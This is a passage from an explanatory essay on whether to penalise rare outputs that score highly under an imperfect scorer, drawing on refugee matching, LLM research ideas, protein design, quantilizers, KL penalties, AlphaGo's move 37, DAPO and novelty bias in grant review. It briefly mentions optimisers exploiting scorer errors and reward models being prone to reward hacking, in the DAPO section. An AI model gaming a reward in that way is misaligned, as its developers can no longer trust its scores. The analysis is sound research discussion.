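The size of the false gain depended on the type of model and the settings. The researchers say their simulation doesn't prove that real matching systems are ineffective. They suspect that optimisers exploit errors on rare cases, such as refugees from a country with few earlier arrivals, but they report the total false gain without separating rare placements from common ones.

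The problem could affect many published results. The researchers found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. In 53 of them, the estimate relied on a predictive model, and in 35 the same model had been used to choose the policy.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with real American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used *inverse probability weighting*, which uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. This method doesn't rely on the model's predictions, but few refugees qualify, so the estimates are noisy. They also used an augmented version, which starts with the model's predictions and corrects them with the errors observed on those refugees.

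In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work. The table shows the estimated gain from the algorithm in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. For the last column, the researchers treated all locations that received less than 1% of refugees as a single place. The algorithm could assign someone to that group but not to a particular location within it.

| Method | All locations separate | Small locations combined |
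|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Augmented version | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of the winner's curse. The estimates broadly agree, which is reassuring because the simulated gains were entirely false. But when all locations are kept separate, the intervals include both no gain and gains well above the prediction. With newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points, while inverse probability weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

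They suggest that regularisation may have made their models underestimate the differences between locations, so the true gains could even exceed the predictions. This is the opposite of what happened in the example with two locations. Which effect dominates depends on how large the real differences are compared with those the method assumes.

The last column is weak evidence about rarity. Combining the small locations lowered the model's prediction by 0.7 points but raised the other two estimates by 3.5 and 5.0. This is what we'd expect if the model had been overrating particular small locations, since the algorithm could no longer pick them individually. However, the researchers combined these locations to reduce noise, not to test this idea. The changes are also small compared with the width of the intervals, so they could easily be due to chance.

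### Research ideas and proteins

Research ideas allow a more direct comparison, because experts can rate an idea before and after someone tries it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 79 specialists in language technology to review 49 ideas from a language model and 49 from human experts, without saying which were which. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts'.

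For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each and writing a short paper about the results. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts', which removed the model's earlier lead.

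So the ideas that had seemed more novel disappointed more. But they came from a language model rather than from experts, and a language model may be worse at the practical details that matter once someone runs the experiment. To isolate the effect of novelty, we'd have to compare novel and conventional ideas that came from the same source and had the same initial rating.

The model repeated itself so much that only about 5% of the thousands of ideas it generated on a topic were distinct. An idea could therefore be new to the reviewers but common in the model's output.

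Protein design is a better field for testing whether rare high scorers do worse, because distance from known proteins is easy to measure and a laboratory can check whether a design works. In *Is Novelty Predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) discuss the basic difficulty, which is that designers must move away from a model's training data to find anything new, but if they trust the model too far from that data, they will probably get proteins that don't work.

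Distant designs can work, though. In *Deep Diversification of an AAV Capsid Protein by Machine Learning* (2021), Bryant, Bashir and colleagues redesigned a 28-amino-acid section of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Of 201,426 variants, 110,689 could still assemble and package DNA. More than half of the working variants (57,348) had 12 to 29 changes in that section, more than natural relatives have on average.

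These totals show that a blanket rule against distant designs would have rejected tens of thousands of working ones, but not whether a distant design was less likely to work than a close one with the same predicted score. Even if success falls with distance overall, the model's lower scores for distant designs may already account for the decline, which would make a further penalty unnecessary.

### A test with matched scores

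To settle whether rare high scorers are worse in practice, a developer could generate many outputs, score them, and group them by kind. The developer would then pair rare outputs with common ones that answer the same prompt and have nearly the same score. Judges who don't know the scores or which outputs are rare would assess the true value of each. If the rare outputs are worse on average, rarity is evidence of error in that setting, and the size of the gap indicates how large the penalty for rarity should be.

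Existing data might be enough for a first study of whether rare high scorers prove worse. In the experiment with 12,600 answers per prompt, every answer has a gold score, and the researchers calculated proxy scores for 800 of the prompts. A kind of answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 13 times per prompt. Someone would still have to group the answers by kind, and the gold scorer is itself a reward model that may score unusual answers wrongly. A stronger study would use a task with a reliable check, such as writing programs that are run against thorough hidden tests.

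The number of checks would be manageable. If 60% of common high scorers and 50% of rare ones were correct, a study would need to check just under 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding enough rare high scorers would be harder and would probably take most of the computing power.

The developer should repeat the comparison at several score levels. In the earlier calculation with two unknown noise levels, rarity mattered a great deal at a score of 2.5 and hardly at all at 6. A developer who tested only the highest scores might find no gap and wrongly conclude that rarity never matters.

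Checking a random sample of rare and common outputs, chosen without regard to score, would also help. If the rare ones are worse in that sample too, a gap among high scorers may reflect their lower average quality rather than larger scoring errors. The developer could also check whether the gap disappears among pairs on which several independently trained reward models agree equally well. If it does, rarity adds no information beyond the models' disagreement.

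Finally, the judges' results should include the spread of true values as well as the average, because rare outputs could be worse on average than common ones with the same score and still include most of the best answers.

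## What a rarity penalty costs when the unusual output is good

A rarity penalty can stop a developer from using an excellent output as well as a badly overrated one. Even if nine in ten of the outputs it blocks should be blocked, the penalty can do more harm than good if the tenth would have been valuable enough.

### The price of rarity under each rule

Quantilizers, the KL penalty and the chi-squared penalty treat outputs with the same rarity and score alike, so they suppress a brilliant answer as much as an equally rare exploit with the same score.

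Suppose an excellent answer has a base probability of one in a million. The cap Carey states for quantilizers applies to any action, good or bad, so a 1% quantilizer will pick this answer at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. A developer would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it once. If the answer has the highest score, best-of-N with a million draws would find it 63% of the time. None of these rules can pick an answer the base model never writes.

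Under the KL penalty, each tenfold drop in base probability offsets 2.3β of score, so an output that is 1,000 times rarer needs a score about 6.9β higher to compensate.

| Rule | What an output needs to be as likely as one that is 1,000 times as common |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer | No score is enough if both are in the top fraction |
| KL penalty | A score about 6.9β higher |
| Chi-squared penalty | A score 1,000 times as far above the threshold λ |

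If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the rarer output needs a score 0.35 higher. If β is 0.2, it needs a score 1.4 higher, which is impossible on that scale.

Penalizing outputs for the uncertainty of their scores has a similar drawback. It reduces the scores of two outputs with the same average score and variance by the same amount, even if one is excellent and the other worthless.

Sometimes a cap lowers the score without adding any protection. Carey finds that when a scorer can overrate an output by only a limited amount but may underrate it by any amount, the best guarantee comes from either taking the highest-scoring output or imitating the base distribution, not from a quantilizer. Suppose the highest score is 10 and the scorer never overrates an output by more than 3. The top output is then worth at least 7, while a quantilizer whose picks have an average score of 9 guarantees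 an average of only 6. A developer who knows that a scorer can overrate outputs only slightly should take the highest-scoring one.

### The break-even rule

To decide whether to block a group of rare high scorers, a developer needs to know three things about the group. One is p, the share that are errors. The others are H, the average harm avoided by blocking an error, and B, the average benefit lost by blocking a good output. Blocking pays if

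p × H > (1 − p) × B

If 90% of rare high-scoring outputs are errors, blocking them all is worse than allowing them all once the benefit of a good output is more than nine times the harm of an error. This break-even ratio is 1 if 50% are errors and 99 if 99% are. In the earlier example, where 32 of 44 rare top scorers were errors, it is about 2.7.

The harm and benefit of blocking an unusual answer both depend on what the developer would use instead. Suppose the best familiar answer is worth 5 and an error is worth 0. Blocking an error then saves 5, while blocking a good unusual answer worth 20 loses 15. If 90% of unusual answers are errors, blocking them saves an average of 4.5 per answer and loses an average of 1.5. Blocking would be a mistake only if the good answers were worth more than 50.

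The error rate alone can mislead when a few good outputs are far better than the rest. Suppose a penalty blocks 100 outputs. Ninety are errors that would each have done 5 units of harm, nine are good outputs that would each have added 1 unit of benefit, and one would have added 1,000. Blocking them avoids 450 units of harm and loses 1,009 units of benefit. A developer who checked 20 of the blocked outputs at random would miss the valuable one 80% of the time, and would then probably conclude the penalty was working well.

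The shares in the formula should also come only from the rare outputs whose selection the penalty changes, which may be a small part of all rare outputs. If the best familiar output scores 5 and the penalty for rarity is 2, rare outputs that score below 5 lose anyway and those that score above 7 still win, so whether the penalty helps depends only on those that score between 5 and 7. If the developer can test those outputs, blocking them also has to be better than testing them for the penalty to be worthwhile.

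### Move 37

A famous example of a good rare output is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game surprised professional players. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional who had played AlphaGo, as saying that the move went against all conventional teaching. He says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would select it.

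This figure came from AlphaGo's *policy network*, which had learned from thousands of expert games to predict the next move. Google DeepMind explains that a second network, the *value network*, predicted the winner from a given position. AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. For each move, the search kept a running estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning, based on the value network and quick simulated games played to the end.

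To decide which move to explore next, AlphaGo's search added a bonus to each move's estimated value. The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, and it shrank each time the search explored that move. The search therefore began with moves that experts would be likely to play. A move with a probability of 0.01% that the search had explored once got the same bonus as a move with a probability of 10% that it had explored about 2,000 times. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

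AlphaGo penalized rare moves, but the penalty shrank as evidence about a move accumulated. The KL penalty on a finished output doesn't shrink with evidence. If AlphaGo had chosen moves by their estimated chance of winning, with a KL penalty towards human play and β at 0.05, move 37 would have been as likely as a move that humans play 10% of the time only if its estimated chance of winning were 35 percentage points higher than that move's. A 1% quantilizer over human moves would have played move 37 at most one time in a hundred.

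Move 37 shows that a rare high scorer can be excellent, but one example doesn't establish that most are. The move is famous because it worked, and we can't estimate from it how often AlphaGo overrated other unlikely moves. AlphaGo also had an unusually good scorer. Because the rules of Go are exact, the program could play a line to the end and check who won. A reward model can't do this for essays or business plans.

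### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers have removed the KL penalty when training models on problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a method for competition mathematics that gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. The researchers chose this rule because reward models are prone to reward hacking. They dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length may have to change a lot from its starting point, so they saw no need to restrict that change. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in leaving out the penalty.

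In theory, the KL penalty would do little here to keep a model from learning a rare correct answer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and a correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one. In the ideal distribution, correct answers are the majority when β is below 2/ln(1000), or about 0.29. With β at 0.04, practically every answer would be correct. But a neural network may not be able to reach that distribution by changing only its answers to one problem. It is more likely to learn general habits, such as checking its work, that change nearly everything it writes and so make the penalty much larger.

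DAPO doesn't measure how much the KL penalty would have lowered accuracy. It adds five other techniques one at a time to a standard training method and reports the accuracy after each addition. Together, the five raise accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30% to 50%. Three of them change how training treats overlong answers or unlikely tokens.

The standard method gave a negative reward to any answer that ran past the length limit, which the researchers noticed could punish sound reasoning just for being long. When they left those answers out of training, accuracy rose from 30% to 36%, so the penalty had hurt accuracy. Later they added a milder penalty that grew gradually as an answer approached the limit, and accuracy rose from 38% to 41%. However, a long answer isn't necessarily a rare one, and the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the techniques.

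Another technique relaxes a limit called *clipping*. With the usual setting, one round of training can raise a token's probability by at most about 20% of its current value. This doesn't restrict a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, and would need at least 22 rounds to reach 0.5. Raising the limit to 28% cuts this to 16 rounds. Before the change, the model's answers to some questions were becoming nearly identical. The higher limit made them more varied, and accuracy rose from 36% to 38%.

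A model can't learn from a good answer that it never generates. DAPO samples 16 answers to each question, so an approach with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 0.16% chance of appearing among them. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models' samples more varied, argues that once the samples are all variants of one solution, training has nothing new to reward and improvement stalls. A penalty that keeps rare approaches rare during training can therefore block good answers and also prevent the model from learning from them.

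Even when answers can be checked, there are some reasons to limit how far training moves a model. DAPO checks only the final answer, and the researchers rewrote many problems so that this answer is a whole number, which is easier to check. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new problem is to find a + b + c. The correct answer (3 + √5)/2 then becomes 10, but so does the wrong answer (2 + √5)/3, so both would earn the same reward. The researchers also evaluated DAPO only on mathematics, so their results can't show whether a model trained without the KL penalty got worse at other things.

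### Raters who prefer familiar text

Some scorers penalize rare outputs without being designed to. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who rate answers for training tend to prefer familiar text, and that this *typicality bias* makes models' outputs less varied.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. From this they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness. They then measured how predictable each answer was to a base model, meaning one that hasn't yet had any alignment tuning. People tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The researchers describe the bias by assuming that

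reward = true value + α × log(base probability) + noise

and they estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Both are clearly above zero.

Suppose that developers train a reward model on such ratings and then train a language model with the usual KL penalty. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the best distribution now gives each output a weight of

(base probability)^γ × exp(true value / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

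Without the bias, γ is 1, and the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good outputs is the same as in the base distribution. The bias increases this ratio. If α equals β, γ is 2, and an output that was ten times as common as an equally good one becomes a hundred times as common. An output that is 1,000 times rarer than another in the base distribution must now be better by 6.9 × (α + β), instead of 6.9β, to be equally likely. We can't put the estimated 0.57 directly into this formula, because the researchers measured predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text.

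The measured preference for familiar wording may be partly justified, since familiar wording is often easier to read, and an easier answer can be more helpful than an equally correct but harder one. But the preference can severely reduce variety. In the paper's illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke about a coffee that got mugged each time.

The researchers' remedy is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. So there, at least, the typical answers had been crowding out some that people liked better.

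Stating the probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for a list of answers, or worse. On one set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for a list reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can also be more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the dataset.

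A developer who selects outputs with a reward model of this kind may already be penalising rarity. An unusual answer with a high score got that score despite the bias, so a further penalty could make an existing error worse.

### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

Expert reviewers may have a similar bias. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers was randomly assigned 15 of the 150 research proposals and scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The average score decided which proposals won.

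To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what fraction of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical publications. After adjusting for the applicants' publication records, the topic and features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

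Reviewers in this study gave novel proposals lower scores, but didn't disagree about them more than about others. The case for distrusting rare high scorers assumes that their scores have larger errors, and there was no sign of that here. However, reviewers could all misjudge a novel proposal in the same way, so the result doesn't rule out large shared errors.

Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misunderstand ideas outside their expertise. But they had no measure of the proposals' true quality, and they say they can't rule out that novel research has worse results on average. If half of the 2.7 points were bias, a very novel proposal that scored 7 would deserve about 8.3, and if none were, it would deserve its 7. A funder would have reason to lower the score further only if reviewers had been too generous to novel proposals, and nothing in the study suggests they were.

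### Slow recognition and wider spread

Published papers give some idea of how novel work turns out. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles from 2001 in all disciplines (1,056,936 articles, according to an earlier summary of the work). They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and more novel if those journals were less closely related.

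Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers varied more in their impact, with a greater chance of major impact but also a higher risk of failure. These papers also took longer to be recognized. They were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period, and they typically appeared in journals with a lower *impact factor* (a measure of how often a journal's recent articles get cited) than expected. A funder who relied on early citations or the journal's prestige would therefore tend to underrate novel work. Citations are only a proxy for scientific value, but the long-run count includes evidence that the early count leaves out.

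If novel papers vary more in value than conventional ones, they can make up a large share of the best work. Suppose that 10% of the papers in a field are novel, and that value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for both kinds. If the standard deviation is 1 for conventional papers and 1.5 for novel ones, about 65% of the papers worth more than 3 will be novel. A funder who refused to support novel work would lose those novel papers and leave the average value unchanged. They would also avoid most of the worst failures, but a failed project usually wastes only its own budget, while other scientists can build on a success for decades.

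### When the cost is small

A rarity penalty does little harm when the developer has plenty of good familiar outputs. Suppose the scorer is perfect and every candidate's true value comes from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. Excluding one unusual candidate lowers the expected value of the best output by only about 0.05 if there are ten familiar candidates, but by 0.56 if there is one. The loss is larger if the unusual candidate's value varies more than the others'. If its standard deviation is 3, excluding it lowers the expected value of the best output by about 0.6 even with ten familiar candidates.

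The penalty also loses little when the best possible output is hardly better than a good one. A translated tax form or a converted measurement can't be much better than correct. In most school mathematics problems, an ingenious method gives the same answer as the standard one. B is close to zero in these cases, so the penalty is worthwhile even if only a small share of the outputs it blocks are errors.

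Blocking can also be right when most of the blocked outputs are good, if an error would do very large or irreversible harm. If 10% of the blocked outputs are errors, blocking does more good than harm when the average harm of an error is more than nine times the average benefit of a good output. If 1% are errors, the harm has to be more than 99 times the benefit. An unusual change to the controls of a chemical plant might save some energy if it works and kill people if it doesn't, so the engineers should reject it even if they think it will probably work.

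The possible harm from an unusual output has to be compared with what happens if the developer uses the familiar one. A patient who is doing well on a standard drug risks a lot by switching to an unusual treatment. But if every standard drug has failed and the patient is dying, staying with those drugs will probably also end in irreversible harm, so refusing the unusual treatment protects the patient from very little.
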